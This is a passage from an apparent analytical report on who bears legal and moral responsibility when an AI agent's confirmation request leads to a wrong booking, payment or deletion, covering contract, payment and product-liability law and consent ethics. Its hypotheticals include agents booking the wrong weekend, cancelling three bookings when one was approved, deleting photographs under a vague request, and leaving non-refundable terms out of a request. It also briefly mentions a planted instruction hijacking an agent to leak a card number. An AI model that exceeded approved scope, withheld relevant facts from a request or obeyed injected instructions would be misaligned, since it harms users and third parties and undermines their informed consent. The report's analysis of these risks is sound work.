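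Approval matters most under this second theory. A user who clicks "Pay $400" beneath the dates 19 to 21 June has authorised that booking, whatever they originally asked the agent to do. A user who clicks "OK" to an unnamed "next step" can argue that they were authorising the booking they had asked for, not the one the agent made.

### Whose confirmation step the law means

Section 10 of the same Act lets an individual avoid the effects of some mistakes if there was no opportunity to prevent or correct them, but it almost certainly gives no remedy to a user whose agent never asked for confirmation.

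The section protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent, so the confirmation step that matters is the rental site's. If the user personally typed the wrong dates and the site took the booking without showing a review page, the user could cancel the booking, provided they notified the site promptly, followed reasonable instructions for returning anything received, and had not benefited from the booking. The official comment suggests that sellers can avoid this outcome by adding a confirmation screen.

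When the user's own agent chooses the wrong dates, section 10 doesn't protect the user, because the comment classes errors by electronic agents as system errors, not individual ones. The site may also have shown a review page that the agent clicked through, which would count as an opportunity to correct the mistake. Under a hand-off, the user types the dates and could rely on section 10 if the site offered no chance to check them.

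Another part of section 10 could be more useful to people who use agents, because it also covers machine errors. It applies when both parties have agreed to use a security procedure for detecting errors. If only one party follows the procedure, and the other would have detected the error by following it too, the party who followed it can avoid the effect of the mistaken record. For example, if the user and the site had agreed that the site would compare each booking with the user's signed limits, and the site skipped the comparison, the user would have a good argument for cancelling.

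Otherwise the ordinary law of mistake applies, which favours the mistaken party more when the other side had reason to know of the mistake. If the agent had written to Ana Ruiz about 12 to 14 June and then booked the following weekend, she would have some reason to suspect an error. Without that message, the booking would look ordinary to her. If the user had approved a clear confirmation request, their claim of mistake would be weaker, because Ruiz could answer that they had seen the dates and accepted them.

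### International rules on unexpected actions

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, included a rule of this kind specifically for automated systems in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2025). The Model Law is a template and has no force until a country enacts it.

Under article 5, a contract remains valid even if no person reviewed the system's actions. Under article 7, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result isn't enough on its own to change this, so the starting point is again that the user made the booking.

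Under Article 8, which countries can leave out, the host can't rely on the booking if two conditions are met: the user couldn't reasonably have expected it, and the host knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user didn't expect it. A clear confirmation request makes the first condition very hard to meet, because the user saw the dates. The first condition is easier to argue with the other two versions. But the host learns nothing from a confirmation request, which goes to the user, so even a user whose agent never asked must still show that the host had grounds for suspicion.

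The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, has gone further for consumers. Its members adopted model rules on "digital assistants" on 15 April 2025, though these aren't binding law either (European Law Institute, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (European Law Institute, 2025) summarises two relevant articles. Article 6 requires suppliers to let consumers confirm or object, or opt out entirely. Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions count as the consumer's when those actions depart from reasonable expectations.

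As summarised, article 22 depends on what the consumer could expect. If the host's knowledge is irrelevant, the rule would help the user in the no-request version even when Ana Ruiz had no reason to suspect anything. She might then lose a weekend's income because of someone else's faulty software. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this concern about fairness to traders at the webinar. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some provisions could be too rigid and hold back innovation. The concern about traders would be weaker if the supplier had to compensate them, and the project includes rules on suppliers' liability to third parties.

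### Whether the payment was authorised

A user who can't cancel the booking may try to recover the money through the bank. In the US, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts, while Regulation Z covers credit cards. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, consumers who give proper notice are usually liable for no more than $50 of unauthorised payments on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card. These limits don't apply to authorised payments.

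Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer has given a card, code or other means of access. The official commentary in CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* gives the example of a relative or colleague who transfers more than the consumer allowed. The consumer bears the whole loss unless they have already told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

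An AI agent doesn't fit the regulation's definition of a "person", which covers human beings and organisations, but that probably doesn't help the user. If the agent is only a tool, the user initiated the transfer. If the vendor initiated it by running the agent, the user gave the card to an organisation, which counts as a "person". Either way, the bank can treat the deposit as authorised, whether or not the agent asked about the dates. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, also concludes that providing credentials creates a presumption of authority, even when the agent exceeds what the consumer intended. The State of AI guide says only that the exception "may apply" and that no court has settled when it does.

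Regulation E also requires banks to deal with "incorrect" transfers, as the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) points out. Booking the wrong weekend probably doesn't make the transfer incorrect, because the agent instructed the bank to send $400 to the host and the bank did so. If the bank had sent $4,000 instead, the user would have a much better case.

Credit card rules give cardholders slightly more room to dispute a charge. CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* treats a use as authorised if the person had actual, implied or apparent authority, which is determined under state or other applicable law. Again, a cardholder who hands over the card is generally liable when the other person exceeds the limits. But if someone without any authority orders over the internet using only the card number and similar details, the issuer can't charge the cardholder even the usual $50. This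 could matter if an agent pays with an employer's card that it finds saved in an employee's browser. The employer may never have allowed the agent to use the card, although its presence in the browser might suggest otherwise.

A cardholder can also create authority by failing to object. In an appeal court decision by Rogers (2004), an employee had run up personal charges on a company's card. The court held that the company had given the employee apparent authority by repeatedly paying the statements without protest. By analogy, a user who lets an agent's unwanted purchases pass for months may find it harder to challenge the next one.

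Both regulations treat a payment as unauthorised if a thief obtained the card by fraud. The user therefore has a strong claim if a planted instruction hijacks the agent and makes it reveal the card number, which the thief then uses. If the instruction instead makes the agent pay the thief, the bank can reply that the user had entrusted the card to the agent. The user has a better argument under Regulation Z, because its commentary also covers someone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud.

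### Disputing the charge

Even an authorised credit card payment may not be final. Goodwin notes that the Truth in Lending Act, the statute behind Regulation Z, lets consumers dispute goods or services that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The user has a weak case that the flat wasn't delivered as agreed, because the host offered the exact weekend booked. They have a stronger case that they didn't accept it if they reject the booking as soon as they see it, though a host who kept the weekend free could reasonably object.

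In practice, the card issuer may reverse the payment through a chargeback, which can move the loss to the merchant. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) treats chargebacks as a way to undo purchases outside an agent's authority, but warns that a dishonest user could have an agent make risky deals and disown the ones that turn out badly. Merchants therefore have good reason to demand proof of approval. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the network's rules let a merchant resist the chargeback by showing that the transaction was properly authorised and authenticated. So the difference between the three versions may have more effect on the chargeback than on the legal definition of an authorised payment.

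### How European payment law differs

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank or other payment provider. If the payer denies authorising it, the provider must show that it authenticated the payment, and its record that someone used the card or account isn't necessarily enough to prove consent.

In the clear version, the user consented to the deposit. In the unclear version, the user probably consented too, if the bank's own security check displayed the amount and payee and the user approved them. Dynamic linking ties that approval to the amount and payee but not to the booking dates, so a user can validly authorise a €400 payment for the wrong weekend.

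The user is better off in the third version if the agent paid with stored details and the bank ran no check. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If it didn't require strong authentication, the user bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently. The bank might still argue that the user had consented in advance to whatever the agent bought. If the agent passed a security check with codes the user had given it, the bank could also argue that the user was grossly negligent with those codes, and gross negligence can make the user liable for the whole loss.

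Britain, which kept similar rules after leaving the EU, is reviewing the question. Chargeflow lists a Treasury consultation on payments by agents.

### What an approval record proves

In all of these disputes, the user, the host and the bank will want to know what the user agreed to. A log entry reading "approved, 14:02" shows that someone using the account clicked a button, but not that the user read the request or that the booking made was the one on the screen.

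A better record preserves the confirmation request exactly as it appeared, along with the user's original instruction and the payment that followed. This record would hurt the user in nearly every dispute if the request showed the wrong dates, but would help if the request left the dates out. If the agent never asked for confirmation, the instruction to book 12 to 14 June may be the user's best evidence.

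In Luitel's example of the shirt that the user told an agent not to buy, the retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. Even if all three records are complete and accurate, none connects the charge to the task. For the flat, the site might similarly prove that it received a booking and the bank that it sent $400, but only the vendor would know which weekend the user wanted.

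Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number that would appear in every company's records of that task. The number would grant no permission by itself. The agent's provider would include it in the signed record of the user's limits, along with the user's account and the agent. Each company would also keep its records in a form that reveals later changes, and the user would get a receipt in plain language. With these records, an investigator could trace the $400 back to the request for 12 to 14 June and find where the dates changed.

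Linked records would still not determine who bears the loss, and Google's payment protocol, AP2, does not determine it either. AP2 also does not specify how long companies must keep the evidence or how a user can retrieve it. These gaps matter in a dispute with the vendor, because the vendor may hold the only copy of the instruction and the request.

Response times could be part of the evidence too. If the user clicked "Pay $400" after half a second, the vendor could use this to show carelessness. But if its logs show that most users click that quickly, the user could argue that the vendor knew its confirmation checkpoint wasn't working.

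### Recovering the loss from the vendor

A vendor could try to use its terms of service to assign the loss, for example by making the user responsible for everything the agent does. Those terms would apply only between the vendor and the user, so they couldn't determine whether Ana Ruiz must return the deposit or whether the bank must refund it.

Under the EU's *Unfair Contract Terms Directive*, a term that a business and a consumer didn't negotiate individually is unfair, and doesn't bind the consumer, if it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment, contrary to good faith. A clause holding users to bookings they approved after seeing the dates would probably survive. It would be harder to defend a clause that also covered payments the agent should have asked about but didn't. The directive protects only consumers, so a company whose agent booked the wrong hotel for an employee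 couldn't rely on it.

US users might sue the vendor for negligence. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to arrange meetings and speaking opportunities at Davos, and the agent agrees to pay a five-figure sponsorship. In the paper's analysis, a court should ask whether the interface gave the user "a meaningful chance to verify" the commitment before the agent made it. The user would be liable for means they controlled or knowingly approved. The developer or another company that supplied the agent might be liable if it allowed the deal without spending caps, limited authority or confirmations suited to the risk.

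Courts have not adopted this proposal, but it distinguishes the three versions of the deposit well. The user had a meaningful chance to catch the error when the request was clear, but not when it was unclear and gave them only a button to press. If there was no request, the vendor's position depends on why the agent didn't ask. If the user had chosen a setting that let the agent pay without asking, the vendor can argue that the user accepted the risk. If the vendor had promised a confirmation before every payment, the missing request is strong evidence against the vendor.

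The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software, without requiring the injured person to prove negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as a $400 deposit paid for the wrong weekend.

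Deletions are different because the directive covers the destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for professional purposes. If a defective agent erases a user's family photographs, the user can claim the resulting financial loss, such as the cost of recovering them. There may be no such loss if a free backup exists. A programmer whose agent deletes a company database would have to claim under other law.

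A national court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. A user who approved "Permanently delete 2,300 photographs" would therefore have a weaker claim than one who approved "Clean up storage". The first user could argue that a product must be safe for reasonably foreseeable use, and that people predictably stop reading after dozens of requests. No court has yet had the chance to rule on that argument under the new directive. Either way, the directive forbids the vendor from excluding or limiting this liability by contract, including in its terms of service.

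### Oversight rules and the AI AGENT Act

The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating the confirmation itself. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. A provider with evidence that its reviewers approve nearly everything would struggle to argue that an approval button alone met this standard.

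However, article 14 covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Chargeflow notes that shopping agents aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the rules for uses on that list don't apply until 2 December 2027. Article 14 therefore doesn't apply to the agent that booked the flat, regardless of how it asked for approval.

In the US, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. It is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill would give users a right to have an AI agent act for them on large online platforms. Agent providers would have to register with the FTC, which could remove those that broke the rules. Providers would also owe users duties that no contract could waive, including following instructions, avoiding foreseeable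 harm, acting with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keeping real-time records that others can audit.

An agent that booked the wrong weekend would probably have failed to follow its instructions, and whether it asked first would help determine whether it took enough care. Violations of the bill could bring civil penalties, but the bill doesn't address how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss from an unauthorised purchase. It also doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user. Luitel adds that the bill would require agents to keep records but wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across the vendor, the retailer and the payment service.

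The bill's effect on browser agents is also uncertain. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill is designed for registered agents that enter a platform through a separate interface, where the platform can recognise them and revoke their access. The bill doesn't address agents that control the user's browser and act on the site as the user, which is how the agent in this dispute made its booking.

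## Judging whether approval makes the user morally responsible

Moral responsibility is separate from legal liability, since the law can require a user to pay for the wrong weekend without a finding that the user did anything wrong. A person is morally responsible for an action if others can fairly praise or blame them for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually require that the person had enough control over the action and knew enough about what they were doing.

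A confirmation checkpoint seems designed to meet both conditions. The request describes the action, and nothing happens until the user clicks. The argument that approval makes the user responsible has three steps:

1. Anyone who knowingly and freely authorises an action is responsible for it.
2. A user who approves an agent's request knowingly and freely authorises the action.
3. Therefore, the user is responsible for the action.

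The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The premise that people are responsible for what they knowingly and freely authorise is hard to deny. A user who reads the dates and the price, thinks for a minute and clicks "Pay $400" can't blame the agent for a trip they later regret. The premise that users approve knowingly and freely is much weaker, because most people in the tests described earlier missed at least some bad requests.

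Even a sound version of the argument would show only that the user is responsible, not that the vendor isn't. A vendor that wants to rule out its own responsibility also needs the premise that it loses responsibility when the user takes it on.

### What the user has to understand

Doctors have faced a similar problem for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts how informed consent replaced an older ethos of trusting the doctor's decisions during the 20th century. But patients often agree to treatment without understanding basic facts about it, so philosophers have asked how much patients must understand for their consent to be valid.

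Millum and Bromwich (2018) argue in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* that valid consent requires very little understanding. People must understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are being asked to consent to. Some confirmation requests fail even this test. A user who can't tell whether "Cancel" stops the payment or cancels the older booking doesn't know how to refuse, and one who is told only that "the next step is needed for your booking" doesn't know what they are agreeing to.

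Millum and Bromwich give the example of a patient, Vincent, who agrees to let a doctor insert "a needle" for a muscle biopsy. He imagines the small kind used for drawing blood, but the doctor means a much larger one. In their analysis, whether Vincent has consented depends on what he and the doctor each took "needle" to mean. If Vincent understood it as any medical needle, he has consented to the large one. If he understood it as only the small kind, he and the doctor have failed to communicate, and he hasn't consented to either.

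The same analysis applies when a user approves "Clean up storage", thinking it refers to temporary files, but the agent is about to delete 2,300 photographs. The user's approval does not cover deleting the photographs.

Consent can also fail when the person understands the action but not its risks. Suppose the agent has found that the rate is non-refundable but leaves this out of the request. The user understands that they are paying Ana Ruiz $400. Millum and Bromwich would still reject the approval if the omission changed the decision, because someone who withholds a relevant fact takes control of the other person's choice. Dougherty reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*. He argues that anyone who seeks consent has a duty to put the other person in a good position to decide, and can't rely on a "yes" that results from neglecting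 this duty.

The duty covers only what the person seeking consent can reasonably be expected to know. Dougherty compares a researcher who gave a patient radium in 1900, before anyone knew that its radioactivity was dangerous, with one who did so in 2000 and kept quiet about the danger. Only the later researcher's silence invalidates the consent. Likewise, a payment request isn't defective just because the host has secretly promised the flat to someone else.

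The medical comparison understates the user's role in one respect. A patient allows a doctor to act, while a user who approves a payment or a message has the agent act in the user's name. So when users do understand a request, they are closer to having taken the action themselves than a patient is.

### Whether failing to read is a fault

Many users don't read requests they could understand. Dougherty argues that consent can still be valid when someone chooses not to learn a fact that the person seeking consent has properly disclosed. He compares this to ticking a box to accept terms and conditions. People who skip terms of reasonable length take responsibility for not knowing what is in them. A payment request of five short lines is well within a reasonable length.

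This shows that the approval counts, but not that the user deserves blame. Philosophers discuss blame in such cases under the heading of culpable ignorance. In the encyclopedia's main example, John presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch. It starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. John had ignored a conspicuous sign above the button. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such a failure a "benighting act", an act or omission by which people leave themselves ignorant of the wrong they later do. Failing to look at the dates before clicking "Pay $400" fits the description.

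Some philosophers think John is to blame only if he knew it was wrong to ignore the sign, or if he didn't know because of an earlier wrong that he committed knowingly. By that standard, a user who clicks out of habit, without ever thinking they should read the prompt, is blameless. The standard also excuses most careless people, which is why many philosophers reject it. One alternative is to blame people for not knowing what they should and could have known, given their abilities and the evidence in front of them. Another is to treat awareness of a risk as enough for blame.

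Both alternatives support blaming a user who approves a short, clear payment request without reading it when nothing prevents them from reading it. They could have seen the wrong dates, and most people know that paying without looking is risky. The fault is carelessness, which is less serious than deliberately booking the wrong weekend. It is worse when more is at stake, so skipping the details before cancelling a room that three friends are sharing is more serious than skipping them for a $5 purchase, which is hardly a fault at all.

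### Whether the user has a real chance to judge

The case for blaming the user is weaker when an agent makes dozens of permission requests. Wang and colleagues write that one instruction to a coding agent, such as "refactor the authentication module", can produce a separate request for each file change, command and outside connection. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It* said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

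Taken literally, that is often untrue. At the speeds that Yan and Hossain and colleagues measured, judging 60 requests would take about 8 to 39 minutes. A user could set aside that time, although the agent would then save them much less time overall. Staying attentive is harder, because nobody can decide to find the sixtieth routine request as interesting as the first.

In one of Dougherty's cases, a doctor gives an anxious patient a sedative known to make people think less clearly and worry less about risks. Under its influence, the patient agrees to an operation. Dougherty considers this consent invalid because the doctor weakened the patient's judgement and then relied on the result. A product does something similar when it asks 59 unnecessary questions and then relies on the answer to the sixtieth.

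The comparison has limits. Unlike a sedated patient, who can't choose to become alert, a tired user can take a break. The doctor could also have waited for the drug to wear off, whereas some agents need frequent decisions from the user. The comparison works best when most of the earlier requests were unnecessary, because the designer could have preserved the user's attention with little downside.

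### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, the loss of Air France Flight 447 and a fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars.

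In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. In the six seconds before the impact, the car's software classified Herzberg as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. It determined that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control and relied on the driver to intervene. KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* reports that the system wasn't designed to alert Vasquez. She began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the impact.

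The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against their growing complacency. A prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, Fortune (2019) reported, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to The Independent.

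Vasquez was at fault, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had asked her to stay alert for hours while a machine did nearly everything, and then to take over within seconds, which people do badly. Elish cites decades of research on this problem in aviation. Elish's point holds even though Vasquez was careless, because a person can be at fault and still take more than a fair share of the blame.

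A user at a confirmation checkpoint has more control than Vasquez had. The agent waits, so the user can take an hour to decide, and a "no" prevents the action. Watch mode, where the agent doesn't wait, is closer to the Uber case. But a long series of approvals can leave a person with formal control and little ability to use it. Elish mentions a 2015 Tesla proposal under which the driver would have "signed off" each automatic lane change by touching the turn signal. A driver who did this 50 times a day would probably stop checking the mirror, but would still have signed off the lane change that caused a crash.

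Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and press reports attributed the overdoses to the computer. A user is in much the same position when an approval request looks accurate but the action it authorizes is quite different from the one it describes.

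### The reply that users choose the tool

Vasquez was an employee doing a job that Uber had designed, whereas someone who books flats with an agent has chosen to delegate, saves time by doing so and can decline any request. It seems unfair for users to enjoy the convenience and then deny responsibility for the mistakes.

Users benefit from an agent's work, which is a good reason for them to bear some of the losses it causes. If an agent saves someone 50 hours a year and once books a slightly worse flat, they have little to complain about. But bearing a loss is different from deserving blame. Dog owners, for example, may have to pay for the damage their dogs do even when they have taken every precaution.

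Choosing to use an agent is also a weaker reason to hold the user responsible than it seems. It doesn't mean choosing each of the agent's actions, and many employees use agents because their employer requires it. Users can weigh the risk properly only if they know how likely they are to miss a mistake, and vendors know more about this than users do. Vendors also benefit from agents, so any argument that users are responsible because they benefit applies to vendors too.

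### When the designer knows that users will miss errors

Dougherty uses an example from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon to show why a choice doesn't settle responsibility by itself. Officials dig up hazardous waste to move it, and a pedestrian who takes a shortcut through the site is injured. Whether the pedestrian's choice makes the injury their own responsibility depends on what they were thinking, but also on whether the officials had a good reason to dig, took reasonable steps to reduce the danger and warned people about it.

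Suppose a company knows from its own tests that most users will approve an agent's payment to the wrong person. The company can't defend such a payment by pointing out that the user approved it, because it knew the user probably wouldn't catch the mistake.

A strong objection is that people can foresee carelessness without being responsible for it. Dougherty himself accepts that for some low-risk studies, researchers owe participants only a clear information sheet, even though researchers know that some participants won't read it carefully. A company that shows a short, clear payment request could argue that it has also done enough.

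The objection is right that a designer who foresees a mistake isn't to blame unless they also had a reasonable way to prevent it. Often there is one, such as the fuller approval request that Hossain and colleagues tested. A designer who knows that fuller requests work better but still uses a one-line description for a $10,000 payment can't blame careless users for all the missed errors. But if the designer has written a good request, removed unnecessary ones and capped the payment, a user who overlooks the wrong dates is mostly to blame.

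A company that could run the test but decides not to has no better excuse than John for not knowing its users' catch rate. It has kept itself ignorant, just as he did by ignoring the sign.

### Sharing responsibility instead of transferring it

If a user and a vendor share a $400 loss, the more the user pays, the less the vendor has to. But blaming the user doesn't reduce the vendor's blame. Suppose a garage fits faulty brakes and the driver ignores a warning light for a week before crashing. The driver's carelessness doesn't make the garage's work any better, and both can be seriously at fault. The NTSB likewise found both Vasquez and Uber at fault.

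A user who carelessly approves a bad action may also be at fault, but the designer is still responsible for their own failings. A vendor therefore can't escape blame for a flawed design by pointing to the user's approval. A designer who has done everything reasonable may be blameless, but that is because the design was careful, and it would be just as true if the user had read every word.

Approval does affect the designer's responsibility in one indirect way. Doctors can reasonably rely on pharmacists to catch some of their errors, as long as pharmacists usually do so. A designer can likewise rely on users' approval to the extent that users catch the agent's errors. If users catch 95% of errors, it may be reasonable to let an agent attempt payments that would be reckless to allow if they caught only 13.6%.

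### People who never saw the request

Everything so far concerns losses to the user. But suppose the user is angry with Ana Ruiz and tells the agent to post a review accusing her of stealing from guests. The agent shows the text, and the user clicks "Post". If the accusation is false, the user has knowingly and freely authorised a wrong against someone else.

The user's approval allows the agent to use the user's account and name. It doesn't waive Ruiz's right not to be defamed, because the user can waive only their own rights. The same goes for a friend who was going to share the older booking and loses a bed when the agent cancels it. But if a guest cancels within the terms Ruiz accepted when she took the booking, she has already agreed to the possibility that she may lose money.

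The user is the main wrongdoer in the review case, but the agent's maker still has duties to Ruiz. Whether a program can have duties of its own is disputed, so "the agent's duty" is best understood as what its maker should build it to do. If the agent has seen messages in which the user admits finding the missing watch, it should point out that the review is false and decline to post it. If it has no evidence either way, it should ask whether the user can support the accusation. It shouldn't refuse every harsh review, since guests have a legitimate interest in warning others and the agent usually can't investigate. The maker should also give people like Ruiz a way to report what an agent has done to them, because they never saw a request they could reject.

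The companies' published rules broadly agree that a user's approval isn't always enough. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models follow users' instructions except in certain categories that call for refusal or extra caution. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should not harm or deceive outsiders on behalf of the people it works for. It also treats as relevant whether the risk falls only on people who have consented to it. These principles are general and leave a lot to the model's judgement in a case like the review.

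### Five cases

The table applies these arguments to mistakes that harm the user. "The maker" means the company that designed the agent and its requests.

| What happened | The user | The maker |
|---|---|---|
| The user carelessly approved a clear request | To blame for not checking | To blame if it could easily have prevented the agent's error |
| The request hid the scope of the action | Not to blame for the hidden part | To blame if it could have shown the scope |
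| The user approved the sixtieth request of the day | Slightly to blame, more so if the request stood out | Mostly to blame if the earlier requests were unnecessary |
| An "always allow" setting from months ago let the action through | Responsible for uses they could have expected | Responsible for uses that went further |
| A classifier approved the action and no human saw it | Responsible at most for choosing the setting | Responsible for the classifier's decision |

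The clear request showed the dates 19 to 21 June, and the user would have noticed the mistake by reading it for a few seconds. But the maker isn't automatically free of responsibility, because the user had asked for 12 to 14 June, and simple software could have compared the two sets of dates before showing the request.

A confirmation request can hide the scope of an action. Suppose the request was "Cancel old booking?" and the agent cancelled three. The user approved at most one cancellation. They would share the blame if the wording had given them a reason to ask how many bookings were involved, as "Clean up all old bookings" would have done. If the application couldn't tell how many bookings the action would affect, it should have disclosed that in the request.

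A user's responsibility for approving the sixtieth request in a day depends on why the agent asked so often and whether that request stood out. If the agent asked about cookie banners and page loads all day, its maker used up the attention the user needed. The user is more to blame if they turned on the extra confirmations themselves, or if the request looked quite different from the rest, such as a $2,000 payment after 59 questions about file names.

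A user who chooses "always allow" approves a type of action, so the limits of that approval depend on what the user could have had in mind. Dougherty discusses someone who agrees to a surprise and gets punched. The punch is a surprise, but the person can reasonably complain that they never agreed to it. Similarly, a user who lets an agent message hosts without asking has probably accepted notes about arrival times, including an occasional wrong one. They haven't accepted a message admitting that they broke a window. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It* had a similar experience when an agent, given access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, changed others too.

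Users should review such settings from time to time, but Wang and colleagues found only two systems with a way to narrow an agent's access. A maker that sent users a reminder every few months, listing what the agent had done under each permission, would have a much better case for holding them to their earlier choice.

When a classifier approves the action, the maker can't say that the user approved it, because nobody asked the user. The user may have chosen to let a model decide, and that choice can be careless, for example if they ignored advice to review changes to live systems personally. If the setting was the default and the user never knew about it, they didn't make that choice. The maker is responsible for how well the classifier judges, because it put its own model in the user's place. If it tested the classifier thoroughly and described its error rate honestly, a rare mistake may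 be nobody's fault, but the maker should still help put it right.
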